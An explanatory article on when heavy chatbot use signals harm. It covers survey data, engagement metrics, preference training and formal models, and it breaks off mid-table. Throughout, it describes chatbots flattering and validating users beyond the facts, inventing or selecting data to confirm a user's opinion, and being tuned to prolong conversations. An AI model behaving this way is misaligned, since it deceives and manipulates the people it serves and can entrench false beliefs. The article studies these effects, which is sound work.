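# When heavy chatbot use signals harm: engagement and wellbeing in personal conversations with AI

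## What engagement and wellbeing mean for chatbot users

Chatbots such as ChatGPT run on large language models, programs trained on huge amounts of text to produce fluent replies. People use them mostly to search, write and work, but many also talk to them about loneliness, relationships and hard decisions. Researchers at the MIT Media Lab call these emotionally involved conversations "affective use". Much of it happens on general assistants, and some on companion chatbots such as Replika, which people use mainly for friendship, romance or emotional support.

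Engagement is how much and how often a person uses a chatbot. Wellbeing is how well the person's life is going over weeks or longer. The two can rise together, since people tend to go back to things that help them. They diverge when engagement rises while wellbeing stays flat or falls.

Helen, an invented user, is 41 and has just moved to a new city for work. She begins by asking a chatbot how to handle a difficult colleague. Within a few weeks she is telling it about most of her day.

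| Measure | Week 1 | Week 12 | Does the company see it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minutes per day | 12 | 48 | Yes |
| Days with a visit, per week | 4 | 7 | Yes |
| Thumbs-up, among replies she rates | 6 in 10 | 9 in 10 | Yes |
| Calls and meetings with friends, per week | 5 | 2 | No |
| Loneliness score (1 to 4, higher is lonelier) | 1.9 | 2.5 | No |

Helen looks like a success on the company's dashboard because she comes daily, stays four times as long and approves of nearly everything she reads. The company would miss the fall in her wellbeing unless someone searched her chats for signs of it. Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026) point out in *Position* that platforms rarely learn whether a conversation later changed what a user did or helped with the original problem, because finding out requires follow-up. The table also doesn't show why Helen's wellbeing fell. Moving to a city where she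 knows nobody could have made her lonelier even without a chatbot.

### How many people use chatbots this way

Pew Research Center's *Search and work are the most common uses for chatbots* (2026) reports that in February 2026, 10% of US adults said they ever used chatbots for emotional support or advice, and 4% for companionship. Because 51% of US adults don't use chatbots, according to Pew data reported by The Next Web (2026), the 10% amounts to roughly a fifth of chatbot users. One in five of all adults under 30 say they use chatbots for emotional support or advice, according to Pew Research Center's *1 in 5 adults under 30 say they get emotional support* (2026). But 49% of adults under 30 also told Pew Research Center (2026) that chatbots hurt people who turn to them for support with loneliness.

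Some surveys report larger numbers, usually because the question was broader. Elon University's *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026) counts 27% of US adult internet users as "AI companion users", a category that includes anyone who had used a chatbot for amusement in the past six months. Of that group, 32% had discussed their feelings with a chatbot, which is about 9% of US adult internet users and close to Pew's figure.

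*Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (Kirk, Davidson and colleagues, 2025) found that 33% of 2,028 adults in Britain had used AI for companionship, social interaction or emotional support in the past year, 8% weekly and 4% daily. General-purpose assistants were the most common choice (68%), and only 5% had used a purpose-built companion. The AI Security Institute's *5 key findings from our first Frontier AI Trends Report* gives the same figures for a sample of the same size, so it does not independently confirm them. *Large Language Models in the UK* (Enock and Margetts, 2026) surveyed a separate sample in December 2025 and found that 31% of those who used chatbots at least weekly did so for personal and emotional support. Daily emotional use is therefore uncommon, but 4% of British adults is around two million people.

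### Measures of engagement

Messages are easiest to count, but message counts are hard to compare between text and voice chats. A person typing may put several questions into one message, while a person speaking asks them one at a time. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a four-week trial of ChatGPT, therefore measured minutes per day.

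Session length can be measured in minutes or turns, where a turn is one contribution to the conversation. According to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* (Smith, Bradbury and Karney, 2025), Microsoft judged its companion chatbot XiaoIce by turns per session, which rose from five in the first generation to 23 in the sixth. A session may be long because the user is absorbed in the conversation or because they cannot get a straight answer.

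The return rate, or retention, is the share of users who come back within a set period, such as a day or a week. OpenAI has treated return visits as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. A thumbs-up measures approval of a single reply rather than engagement, and it comes only from users who choose to rate replies.

None of these measures has an agreed threshold for heavy use, so a heavy user in one study could be among the lightest in another. The heaviest user in Fang and colleagues' trial averaged just under 28 minutes a day. Smith and colleagues cite a survey of 19 Replika users who averaged between two and three hours a day.

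### Measures of wellbeing, and the size of effects

Most studies measure wellbeing with questionnaires. Fang and colleagues measured loneliness with the ULS-8, in which people rate eight statements, such as "I lack companionship", from 1 (never) to 4 (always). They measured social contact with family and friends separately, on a scale from 0 to 5, because how lonely people feel doesn't always match how much company they have. The PHQ-9, a common measure of depressive symptoms, asks how often nine problems, including low mood, poor sleep and loss of interest, have bothered someone over the past two weeks. The Comprehensive Inventory of Thriving, which the psychologists Rong Su, Louis Tay and Ed Diener published in 2014, is much broader. Its 54 items cover relationships, meaning, mastery, autonomy, optimism, absorption in daily activities, and satisfaction and mood.

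Mood straight after a chat is a poor measure of wellbeing. In the Elon University survey, 77% of companion users said they often or sometimes felt better after an interaction, and 16% said they felt worse. Either answer could come from someone whose life is improving, staying the same or getting worse. Anderson and colleagues illustrate this with athletes, who may suffer in the gym and be better off for it, while an evening of snacks and scrolling feels good but may have little benefit.

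Two further scales measure the person's relation to the chatbot. Emotional dependence means needing the chatbot for comfort and feeling distress when it is unavailable. Problematic use means excessive or compulsive use with bad consequences. When a study compares problematic use with minutes of use, some of the correlation comes from the scale's wording, because "excessive" already refers to quantity.

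Researchers use standardised effect sizes to compare results from different scales. The most common is Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how widely individual scores spread. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large. At the start of Fang and colleagues' trial, loneliness averaged 2.22 with a standard deviation of 0.77, so an effect of d = 0.2 would be 0.15 points. A person's score changes by about that much when they change one of the eight answers by one step.

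Surveys more often report a correlation, r, which runs from −1 to 1. An r of 0.1 between minutes of use and loneliness means that differences in minutes account for 1% of the variation in loneliness (r squared). When the outcome is yes or no, studies report an odds ratio. If 10% of light users are depressed, an odds ratio of 2 for heavy users means that about 18% of them are depressed.

All of these are averages, and an average can hide a badly affected minority. If 5% of users became lonelier by a full standard deviation and the rest did not change, the average effect would be 0.05 standard deviations, which most trials would be too small to detect.

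### Liking and wanting

Addiction research distinguishes liking, the pleasure an experience gives, from wanting, the drive to seek it again. This distinction may partly explain why someone would keep returning to a chatbot that does not help them. Liking and wanting usually go together, but they depend on partly different brain systems. *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On* (Robinson and Berridge, 2024) describes rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in key reward areas. They no longer pursued food or any other reward, but they still showed the normal facial signs of enjoyment when a sweet solution entered their mouths.

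People can also want something without liking it. In one experiment, cocaine users could press one button for a dose of cocaine too weak to feel or another for salt water. They said both were worthless, but pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge theorize that repeated drug use makes the wanting system overreact to cues in vulnerable people, while liking stays the same or declines.

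Kirk and colleagues applied the distinction between liking and wanting to chatbots. To measure liking, they asked people after each conversation how likeable and how engaging the chatbot was, so "engaging" here refers to appeal, not amount of use. To measure wanting, they looked at signs such as sadness when the week's conversations ended and the intention to seek AI companionship in future. Over four weeks, liking and wanting diverged. This parallel with drugs is behavioural and does not show that chatbots change the brain as drugs do. Robinson and Berridge also estimate that even among people who try heroin, only 25 to 40% become addicted.

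The product measures only loosely match the distinction between liking and wanting. A thumbs-up is closer to liking and a return visit is closer to wanting, though people also return to things simply because they are useful.

### How preference training can produce sycophancy

A reply can please a user for good or bad reasons, and the method companies usually use to train chatbots, reinforcement learning from human feedback, does little to distinguish between the two.

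1. The developer takes a language model that can already hold a conversation and has it write two or more replies to the same message.
2. People read the replies and choose the one they prefer.
3. The developer trains a second model, the preference model, to predict those choices. It gives every reply a score. If reply A scores s points more than reply B, the predicted chance that a person prefers A is 1 / (1 + e^(−s)).
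4. The developer adjusts the chatbot to make high-scoring replies more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from its starting behaviour.

The last step can amplify raters' slight preferences. Suppose raters choose an agreeable reply over a franker one 55% of the time. The preference model will score the agreeable reply about 0.2 higher. If the chatbot initially wrote the two equally often, and the penalty has a weight of 0.1 (a common setting), full optimisation multiplies the odds of the agreeable reply by e^(0.2/0.1), or about 7.4. The chatbot then gives the agreeable reply 88% of the time.

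The result can be sycophancy, a tendency to agree with, flatter or affirm users beyond what the facts or their interests support. Validation is broader and includes any reply that affirms a user's feelings, beliefs or actions, whether or not that is warranted. If Helen writes that an old friend took two days to answer a message, the reply "that sounds hurtful" validates her feeling, perhaps rightly. The reply "she obviously doesn't value you" is sycophantic if the delay is the only evidence. Anderson and colleagues argue that training on preferences teaches models to conflate support with endorsement, because both score well in the moment. In *Human-like conversational agents as social partners*, a review of 58 sources, Li, Geng and colleagues (2026) also note that this training can increase deference along with supportive language.

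The four steps don't have to lead to this outcome, since raters who preferred candour would produce a more candid chatbot. The harder problem is that raters see the reply but never learn what happened to the friendship afterwards. Product goals can add to the pressure towards validation. A training loop forms when users' approval or return visits help shape the next version of the chatbot, and that version validates users more and so earns more approval.

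### Three claims about heavy use

"Heavy use signals harm" can mean at least three things. It can mean that heavy users are worse off than light users, that a person's wellbeing falls as their own use grows, or that a new model raises use and lowers wellbeing among the people who receive it.

Each of these claims can be true without the others. Imagine one user who averages 10 minutes a day with a loneliness score of 1.8, and another who averages 60 minutes with a score of 2.8. Suppose each user's score drops by 0.1 in weeks when they chat for ten minutes more. The heavy user is much lonelier, but both are less lonely in weeks when they chat more. Similarly, people who take the most painkillers are often in the most pain, even though the drugs relieve it. A new version of the chatbot could also harm people without changing the gap between heavy and light users, if it made everyone lonelier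 by the same small amount.

### Four explanations, and how studies can separate them

If a survey finds that heavy users are lonelier, there are several possible explanations. Chatbot use may have caused the loneliness, for example by displacement, where chatbot time replaces time with people, sleep or other activities. Loneliness may have caused the use, as it would if Helen's evenings were empty before she started using the chatbot. Something else may have caused both, such as an illness that keeps someone at home, with more hours for chatting and fewer for friends. Or the sample may be skewed. A researcher will find miserable heavy users on a forum for people trying to quit companion chatbots, but may find delighted ones on a fan forum. Smith and colleagues note that most studies in the field have used small convenience samples or current users who selected themselves.

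More than one explanation can be true at once. Fang and colleagues cite earlier findings that lonely people spend more time on social media, compare themselves with others, feel lonelier and then use it more.

A representative sample corrects most of the skew, and statistical adjustment accounts for third factors, but only those the researchers measured. A survey taken at one moment still cannot show whether loneliness or heavy use came first. A panel study, which questions the same people repeatedly, can show whether loneliness in March predicts heavier use in June or the other way round. Comparing each person only with themselves also removes the effect of anything that stays constant about them, such as personality, but not the effect of a divorce that brings loneliness and late-night chatting in the same month.

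Randomised trials give the strongest evidence about cause because chance decides which group each participant joins, so neither prior distress nor a third factor can systematically explain a difference between the groups. This applies only to what the trial randomises. Fang and colleagues randomly assigned text or voice and the type of conversation, but participants chose how long to talk beyond a five-minute daily task. Any link between minutes and loneliness in that trial is therefore open to the same doubts as one found in a survey. Every group also used a chatbot, so a change across all participants could come from something else, such as the season. Kirk and colleagues randomly assigned variants of one model, from cold to very warm, which isolates the effect of the model's manner. But their schedule of short weekday conversations set much of the use in advance, so the trial provides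 little evidence about people who choose to talk for three hours a night.

Case reports can give the order of events in one person's life in great detail, but they have no comparison to show what would have happened otherwise. The best way to test the claim about versions is to give different versions to randomly chosen users and let them use the chatbot as they like. Companies already run such tests, but as Anderson and colleagues observe, the tests centre on engagement and satisfaction, so they usually don't measure the wellbeing half of the claim.

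## Theory: why people may keep using what does not serve them

Companies that track engagement rather than wellbeing can defend the practice by appealing to what economists call revealed preference, the idea that what people freely choose shows what they value. OpenAI's *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) applies this reasoning to return visits, which the company tracks as evidence that people find ChatGPT useful.

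The argument is stronger for repeated choices than for single ones. An advertisement can trick someone into trying a product once, but by the eightieth use they know what it is like. Helen opens the chatbot by choice and can close it whenever she likes. She also knows things that a loneliness questionnaire leaves out, such as whether the conversations are interesting and how dull her evenings were before. Her chatbot use should be compared with what she would otherwise be doing, which may be sitting alone in a flat in a city where she knows nobody. Anyone who thinks the chatbot is bad for her needs a reason to overrule a judgment she makes again every day.

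Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, illustrate such a reason with a bowl of potato chips at a party. A guest eats nearly all of them and the host refills the bowl, though the guest may have hoped the host would take it away. Refilling the bowl would have been fine if it had held salad, but a nearly empty bowl looks the same in both cases.

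People's willingness to pay to restrict themselves is good evidence that such conflicts are real, because a person who always did what they wanted would have no use for restrictions. *Digital addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2026) reports a 2020 experiment with about 2,000 American adults, whose phones recorded their time on social media, YouTube and web browsers. Randomly chosen participants could set daily time limits for each app, which took effect the next day. Nobody required or paid them to use the limits, but 89% did, and their app use fell by 22 minutes a day (16%) over 12 weeks. On average, they would have paid $4.20 to keep the feature for three more weeks.

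Using these results in an economic model, Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems account for 31% of participants' social media use, or 48 minutes a day. The amount varies widely, from less than 10 minutes a day for 22% of participants to more than 100 minutes for 13%. The researchers guided participants through setting their limits, and they think simply offering the feature would have had a smaller effect.

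It is debatable which choice reflects what a person really wants. Someone who plans to read history and ends up watching comedy may have been wrong about wanting to read history. Kleinberg and colleagues assume that forward-looking preferences are the real ones. This assumption is most convincing for people who ask for limits, but about 42% of the participants in the 2020 experiment didn't want to change their phone time. *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a finding by Reinecke and Hofmann that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals, but people may not regret all of those sessions, because some may have been worth the delay.

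### The model of two selves

Kleinberg and colleagues describe a user as two decision-makers. The impulsive self responds only to the item in front of it. The deliberate self looks ahead and weighs the platform against other uses of the time. The user goes through a stream of items, such as posts or videos, and four quantities determine what happens:

- **Moreishness (p)** is the probability that an item tempts the impulsive self. If it does, the user moves on to the next item without considering whether to leave.
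- **Span (q)** is the probability, after each item, that the deliberate self is still interested.
- **Value (v)** is the average benefit of an item to the deliberate self while that interest lasts. Afterwards, items are worth nothing.
- **The outside option (W)** is what the user gives up by spending the time on one more item.

A session then has two stages. While the deliberate self is interested, the user gains v − W per item, for an average of 1/(1 − q) items. Once it has had enough, the user stays only as long as the impulsive self keeps taking the next item. This stage lasts p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W. Adding the two stages together gives:

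Expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

Expected net benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

Suppose W = 1, v = 1.5 and q = 0.8. With no temptation (p = 0), the user stays for 5 items and gains 2.5. At p = 0.5, the session lasts 6 items and the user gains 1.5. At p = 0.7, the session lasts about 7.3 items, so engagement is nearly 50% higher than with no temptation, but the user gains less than 0.2.

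The deliberate self also decides whether to open the product, knowing that the impulsive self may prolong the visit. If the expected net benefit is negative, the user stays away and the session length is zero, which in this example happens once p passes about 0.71. The longest average session the platform can achieve is therefore 7.5 items, at which point the user gains nothing over the alternative. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that whenever a platform can change only moreishness, the setting that maximises engagement leaves the user with a net benefit of zero. The company would see engagement climb steadily until users suddenly quit "cold turkey".

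If content becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish, the user's benefit may grow at first and shrink only as moreishness increases further. Engagement can also mislead without any temptation, when a product takes longer to give people what they came for. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a series of long instructional videos where one short video would have done. They also prove that maximising engagement comes close to maximising the user's benefit if no content is very moreish and all of it has similar value. So whether engagement is a good measure depends on the content, and a company can't tell from session lengths alone which kind it has.

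### A simplified chatbot example

This example uses invented numbers and merges the two stages into one. Each message leads the user to send another with probability p, so the average conversation lasts 1/(1 − p) messages. The alternative, perhaps phoning a friend, is worth 0.8 for the time one message takes.

| | Version A | Version B | Version C | Does the company see it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
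| Chance that a message draws the user on | 0.80 | 0.95 | 0.95 | Yes, from conversation lengths |
| Average messages per conversation | 5 | 20 | 20 | Yes |
| Average value per message | 1.0 | 0.6 | 1.0 | No |
| Value of the alternative | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | No |
| Net benefit per conversation | +1 | −4 | +4 | No |

Version B might validate everything the user writes and end each reply with a question. Version C might be an absorbing language tutor. When the company tests either one against Version A, it sees use quadruple. The user's net benefit also quadruples with Version C but turns negative with Version B.

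Companies do optimise chatbots for engagement. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026) describes 15 development cycles that aimed to improve engagement, steerability (how well the chatbot follows instructions) and safety in a chatbot with millions of users. Expressions of romantic interest may also keep users talking. In the chat logs analysed in *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026), conversations continued for more than twice as long after such messages, though this is only a correlation.

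Interrupting users could help a company tell Version B from Version C. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a suggested break gives the deliberate self a chance to leave. If many users leave as soon as they see the suggestion, temptation was probably keeping them there. OpenAI began showing break reminders during long sessions in August 2025, so it could in principle run this test.

### Why someone would open Version B

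Someone who foresaw a loss of 4 and chose deliberately would never open Version B. Anyone who keeps using it must either be misjudging its effect or no longer be deliberately choosing to open it.

Misjudging the length of the conversation would be enough to make Helen use the chatbot at a loss. Suppose that the first 12 messages in Version B are worth 1.0 each and the last 8 are worth nothing, which gives the same average of 0.6. If Helen stopped after 12 messages, she would gain 2.4. She therefore has a good reason to open the chatbot if she expects to stop there, but she loses 4 overall because she carries on. Participants in the 2020 experiment similarly underestimated their own future use, and did so consistently. In *Digital Addiction*, an earlier paper on the same experiment, Allcott, Gentzkow and Song (2021) also found that people paid little attention to how present use forms habits.

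People can learn from such mistakes. After a month of late nights, Helen might limit her use or delete the app. The theory predicts lasting losses only for people who keep making the same mistakes or who open the app out of habit.

The user's outside option matters just as much. If it is worth 0.4 rather than 0.8, Version B yields a net benefit of +4. The same chatbot can therefore help people who have little else to do in the evening while harming those who would otherwise be with company they enjoy.

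But an outside option can also get worse. If Helen's long conversations lead her to neglect her friends, the value of her outside option might fall from 0.8 to 0.4. Twenty messages would still be worth 12 to her, but the same time with friends would be worth 8 instead of 16. Each conversation would then be a sensible choice, although she would be worse off than when she had the better alternative. Kleinberg and colleagues' model does not include this kind of change, but they note that models of addictive substances do allow past consumption to alter how much people later benefit from using or abstaining.

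### Return rate as a measure

Session length depends on decisions people make in the middle of a conversation, when the impulsive self has the most influence. The decision to return usually comes hours later, when people have had more chance to think about whether the last visit was worthwhile. Return rates also show when people leave. Suppose a new version drives away a fifth of users and doubles conversation length for everyone else. Average length doubles and total messages rise by 60%, so only the drop in returning users indicates a problem.

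Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues, in *System-2 Recommenders*, propose a way to estimate benefit from the timing of return visits. The researchers, who work at Meta, assume that each visit temporarily makes further visits more likely, through two effects that fade at different speeds. A visit at time t′ adds this amount to the user's rate of visits at a later time t:

a₁b₁e^(−b₁(t − t′)) + a₂b₂e^(−b₂(t − t′))

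The first term represents the pull of impulse and the second the pull of usefulness. The a's set how many further visits each effect produces, and the b's set how fast it fades. In most of the simulations b₁ was 4 and b₂ was 1, so after one unit of time 2% of the impulsive pull remained, compared with 37% of the useful pull. Agarwal and colleagues prove that, under certain assumptions, visit times are enough to separate the two effects. In their simulations, recommending items by estimated usefulness benefited users much more than recommending by engagement whenever the two conflicted.

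Those simulations used data generated by the same model, so they don't show that real impulses fade faster than real benefits. When the researchers made both effects fade at the same speed, the method could no longer tell what the user found useful from what was only moreish. A lasting compulsion would cause this problem, and Agarwal and colleagues say they do not model long-term addictive behaviour.

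Habits can last for weeks. In another part of the 2020 experiment, Allcott and colleagues paid people $2.50 for each hour they cut from their social media use over three weeks. Use fell by 56 minutes a day. Six weeks after the payments ended, they were still using social media 12 minutes a day less than the control group. Their earlier use had apparently been sustaining their later use. Allcott and colleagues point out that a habit can be good for someone, but a return visit made out of habit is little evidence that the last visit helped. In Kirk and colleagues' trial of AI companionship, wanting and liking diverged over only four weeks.

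Return rate also becomes less reliable once a company tries to maximise it. Agarwal and colleagues warn that a platform could increase its daily active users by making each session leave people wanting more, so that they come back the next day.

### The Facebook experiments

If people use a product only because it benefits them, taking it away should make them worse off. *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues, 2020) tested this in a randomised experiment in which some participants deactivated Facebook for the four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. These participants spent more time socialising with family and friends and watching television alone. Their subjective wellbeing rose by 0.09 standard deviations compared with the control group. After the experiment, they used Facebook much less and put a lower monetary value on it. This suggests that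 their earlier valuations, which a revealed-preference analysis would treat as accurate, had been too high.

The improvement in wellbeing was small, at 0.09 standard deviations. On the loneliness questionnaire in Fang and colleagues' chatbot trial, that would be about 0.07 points, the same change as if roughly half the participants had moved one of their eight answers by one step. Allcott and colleagues (2026) estimate that an effect of this size is 25 to 40% of the effect of psychological interventions such as self-help and individual therapy.

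Two much larger experiments before the 2020 election found even smaller effects. The libertarian magazine Reason (2025) reports that they included 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users, and that eight of the 27 co-authors worked for Meta, which owns both platforms. The treatment groups deactivated their accounts for six weeks, and the control groups for only the first. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users’ Emotional State* reports that deactivation improved an index of happiness, depression and anxiety by 0.060 standard deviations for Facebook and 0.041 for Instagram. Reason concludes that there is little evidence that social media hurts its users.

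That fairly describes the average size of the effect, but the results are still awkward for revealed preference, because in all three experiments people felt slightly better without a product they had freely chosen. One possible defence is that people use Facebook for reasons other than their mood. Those who deactivated it in 2018 knew less about the news, and a person might reasonably accept feeling slightly worse to be better informed.

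People can also overuse a product and still benefit from it overall. Allcott and colleagues estimate that self-control problems with social media cost Americans about $20 billion a year. They also cite estimates that individual platforms give US users benefits worth between $50 billion and more than $300 billion a year, beyond what users pay.

### How chatbots differ from feeds

Many people stay on social media because other people are there. Allcott and colleagues cite research by Bursztyn and colleagues (2025) in which some users would have preferred a platform not to exist but stayed for fear of missing out. A chatbot works just as well if none of the user's friends have it. Chatbot users therefore have one less reason to keep using something they would rather do without, so their return visits are somewhat better evidence of benefit than return visits to social media.

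A chatbot can adapt to the individual much more closely than a feed can, because it writes a new reply to what the user has just said instead of choosing among posts that other people have written. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) extends the model of two selves to systems that adapt to their users. One of the paper's examples is a therapy chatbot whose affirming replies lengthen conversations while delaying progress.

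In Shirali's model, the deliberate self decides whether to engage with what the system offers, and the impulsive self determines how long the engagement lasts. Users can steer the system by refusing what they don't want to encourage. Suppose that validating conversations last 20 messages and candid ones last 5. A system that maximises messages will keep offering validation unless the user refuses it more than three times in four, because a user who accepts one validating conversation in four still averages 5 messages per offer, as many as a candid conversation brings. With each refusal, the user also loses whatever good the conversation would have done. Shirali shows that only users who look far enough ahead will find refusing worthwhile, and that the system steers the rest towards its own objective.

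Users can steer a system much more easily if they can show that they don't want something through a signal that takes a little effort, such as an extra click. Chatbot users can do even better by typing "tell me if you think I'm wrong". But they have to want candour at that moment, and a chatbot trained to please may not stay candid. OpenAI acknowledged in 2025 that one update had made ChatGPT too agreeable.

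Chatbots also do many tasks that have a natural end, unlike a conversation about loneliness. Once a letter is written, the user has little reason to stay, and OpenAI says that less time in the product is often a sign that it worked. *What ChatGPT Users Want*, an article about a study of 1.58 million messages, reports that writing made up 28.1% of use, guidance 28.3% and information-seeking 21.3%. About one message in ten involved tutoring, according to UNU's *What over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About ChatGPT Use*.

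People often use one chatbot for both work and personal conversation, which makes return rate harder to interpret than it is for a feed. Helen may come back every morning because the chatbot is excellent at drafting her reports, and every night because she can't stop talking to it about her old friends. If the night-time conversations are making her lonelier, her return rate will not show it, since she would be back the next morning anyway.

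## Theory: how a chatbot's agreement strengthens beliefs and repeat use

The model of two selves explains how people can stay in a conversation too long, but it treats their beliefs as fixed. Personal conversations can change what people believe about their friends, their work or themselves. If a chatbot keeps agreeing with a user, those beliefs may grow stronger and give the user more reason to come back. This could happen through two feedback loops: a conversation loop between one user and the chatbot over days or weeks, and a training loop between the company and all its users over successive versions of the chatbot.

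### The conversation loop

Suppose Helen tells the chatbot that her old friend has again taken two days to answer a message, and it replies that she deserves better. She feels understood and a little surer that the friend has lost interest. So she doesn't ring a mutual friend, who would have told her that the old friend has a sick child. The next evening, she doesn't feel she can talk to her old friend, so she confides more in the chatbot.

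Each link in this story is a separate causal claim, which could fail even if the others hold.

| Link | Test | Result in favour | Result against |
|---|---|---|---|
| The user confides and the chatbot affirms | Describe the same quarrel to the chatbot from each person's side | It agrees with whoever is telling the story | It gives the same judgment both times |
| The user feels understood and more certain | Randomly assign people to affirming or neutral replies | The affirmed group feels better understood and is surer of being right | Both groups feel equally understood and equally sure |
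| The user consults other people less | Follow both groups for several weeks | The affirmed group asks friends for advice less often | Both groups ask equally often |
| The user returns and confides more | Let both groups use the chatbot as they like | The affirmed group comes back more often and discloses more | The affirmed group comes back no more often, or drifts away |

People may confide more in a chatbot because they are less afraid of its judgment, according to *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*. The article adds that psychiatric vulnerability may lead to intensive use, which then worsens the condition.

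*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that people can become more certain without gaining any knowledge. If a chatbot picks examples to fit a user's hypothesis, those examples provide no evidence about whether the hypothesis is true, but a user who mistakes them for independent evidence becomes more confident anyway. In an experiment with 557 people trying to discover a number rule, only 5.9% of those using an unmodified chatbot succeeded, compared with 29.5% of those who saw random examples that obeyed the rule. Confidence rose by 5 points out of 100 with the chatbot and fell by 57 with the random examples. So the chatbot added little certainty, but it prevented the doubt that would have made people look further.

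The evidence on whether people then consult others less is indirect. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) reports the effect in its title, but people who find their friends more tiring may still ask them for advice.

The evidence conflicts on whether sycophancy makes people more willing to use a chatbot again. Batista and Griffiths cite experiments in which people rated sycophantic replies more highly and were more willing to return. But in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026), making an already sycophantic chatbot more sycophantic led participants to find it less useful and less enjoyable. They were also slightly less willing to use it again, though this result was statistically weak. The participants were making decisions on topics such as investments and public policy, and people may want more agreement when they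 confide a hurt than when they make such decisions.

Even if every link in the loop holds, use need not keep growing. Suppose ten extra minutes of chat one week lead to five extra the next, then two and a half, and so on. The weekly increase shrinks toward zero, and the extra time totals 20 minutes, including the first ten. Use would keep growing only if ten extra minutes led to more than ten the following week.

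### The training loop

Preference training amplifies raters' slight taste for agreement. *Technological folie à deux* (Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2026) traces that taste to familiar human biases: people favour information that supports what they already believe, reason their way towards comforting conclusions and prefer the company of like-minded people. The paper describes the resulting sycophancy as proxy failure, in which optimising a stand-in for a goal (here, the thumbs-up) can lead away from the goal.

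To test for a training loop, a company could train two versions of one model, using its users' ratings or return visits for only one of them. If the loop exists, that version should validate users more, and users should rate it higher or return more often as a result. The difference in validation between the two versions should then grow as the company retrains on the new feedback. If a difference appears but never grows, training on user feedback causes sycophancy without a continuing loop.

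Conlon and Schwardmann's results suggest that such a loop may stop on its own. They sent the same opening messages to 102 other models from 17 companies and found no trend towards greater sycophancy over time. They suggest that chatbots may already provide about as much validation as users like. That would still be a problem if users like more validation than is good for them.

Sycophancy may also arise from how users check answers. Cheng and Reshidi (2026), in *AI Sycophancy from Surprise-Based Verification*, consider a company that wants its model to look as reliable as advertised to users who can't tell how reliable it is. If users check surprising answers much more often than expected ones, the company does best when some answers lean towards what users already believe, even if agreement itself earns no reward. In that case, removing users' approval from training would not remove sycophancy.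 The theory also predicts that sycophancy will vary between topics with the model's reliability on each, which researchers could test.

### A model of false certainty

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*, model how agreement can lead to a delusional spiral, in which a user grows more and more confident of a false belief. Their user is an ideal Bayesian, someone who revises her beliefs exactly as probability theory requires. She is considering a question with two possible answers, H = 0 and H = 1, and the truth is H = 1. In the paper's example, H = 1 means that vaccines are safe. She starts out undecided, at 50%, and each round of conversation has four steps:

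1. The user voices an opinion, chosen at random in proportion to her beliefs. If she is 70% confident that H = 0, she has a 70% chance of voicing that opinion.
2. The bot privately draws two data points, which might be two of the day's headlines about vaccines. Each data point is a 1 with probability 3/5 if H = 1, and with probability 2/5 if H = 0.
3. The bot reports one data point. With probability π, it gives whichever report most strengthens the opinion the user has just voiced, even if it has to invent the data. Otherwise it picks one of the two data points at random and reports it truthfully.
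4. The user updates her belief, and the next round begins.

Nothing in these rules favours the false answer, since a sycophantic reply supports whatever the user has just said.

For a user who trusts the bot completely, a report of 0 has probability 3/5 if H = 0 and 2/5 if H = 1, so it multiplies her odds on H = 0 by (3/5)/(2/5) = 1.5. A report of 1 divides them by 1.5. Her belief therefore depends only on how far the misleading reports outnumber the others.

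| Lead of misleading reports | Odds on the false answer | Confidence in the false answer |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 1.5 to 1 | 60% |
| 4 | 5.1 to 1 | 84% |
| 8 | 25.6 to 1 | 96% |
| 11 | 86.5 to 1 | 98.9% |
| 12 | 129.7 to 1 | 99.2% |

Chandra and colleagues count a conversation as a catastrophic spiral if the user ever reaches 99% confidence in the false answer, which takes 12 more reports for the false answer than for the true one. With an honest bot, 60% of the reports point to the truth, so the chance of this ever happening is (2/3)^12, or about 0.8%.

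A sycophantic bot is more dangerous because its reports depend on what the user already believes. If p is her confidence in the false answer, the chance that the next report supports it is πp + 0.4(1 − π). At π = 0.5, this chance is 45% while she is undecided, so she still tends to drift towards the truth. Once she is more than 60% confident in the false answer, the next report is more likely to mislead her than to correct her. A lead of two misleading reports is enough to take her to 69%. Chandra and colleagues cite measurements from 2025 that put π between 50% and 70% for leading models, and they treat this range as a rough guide.

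They simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each value of π from 0 to 1, in steps of 0.1. Even at π = 0.1, spirals were significantly more common than with an honest bot. At π = 1, half of the users spiralled, because no true information reaches them and they end up believing one answer or the other by chance. Konigsberg (2026), in *The Sycophancy Externality*, re-ran the model with 50 rounds and found that 44.5% of users spiralled at π = 0.8.

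Chandra and colleagues also simulated a bot that invents data at random rather than to please the user. It caused spirals too, but fewer than the pleasing bot did at every value of π above zero. Some of the harm therefore comes from false information, and some from matching it to the user's opinion.

### Why true statements and warnings leave some risk

One possible remedy is to prevent the bot from inventing anything, but it can still choose which of its two data points to report. At least one of them supports the false answer 64% of the time (1 − 0.6²). An honest bot picking at random would report such a point 40% of the time.

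The model's settings imply the following shares of trusting users who would eventually reach 99% confidence in the false answer if the conversation never ended:

| π | Bot that can invent data | Bot restricted to true data |
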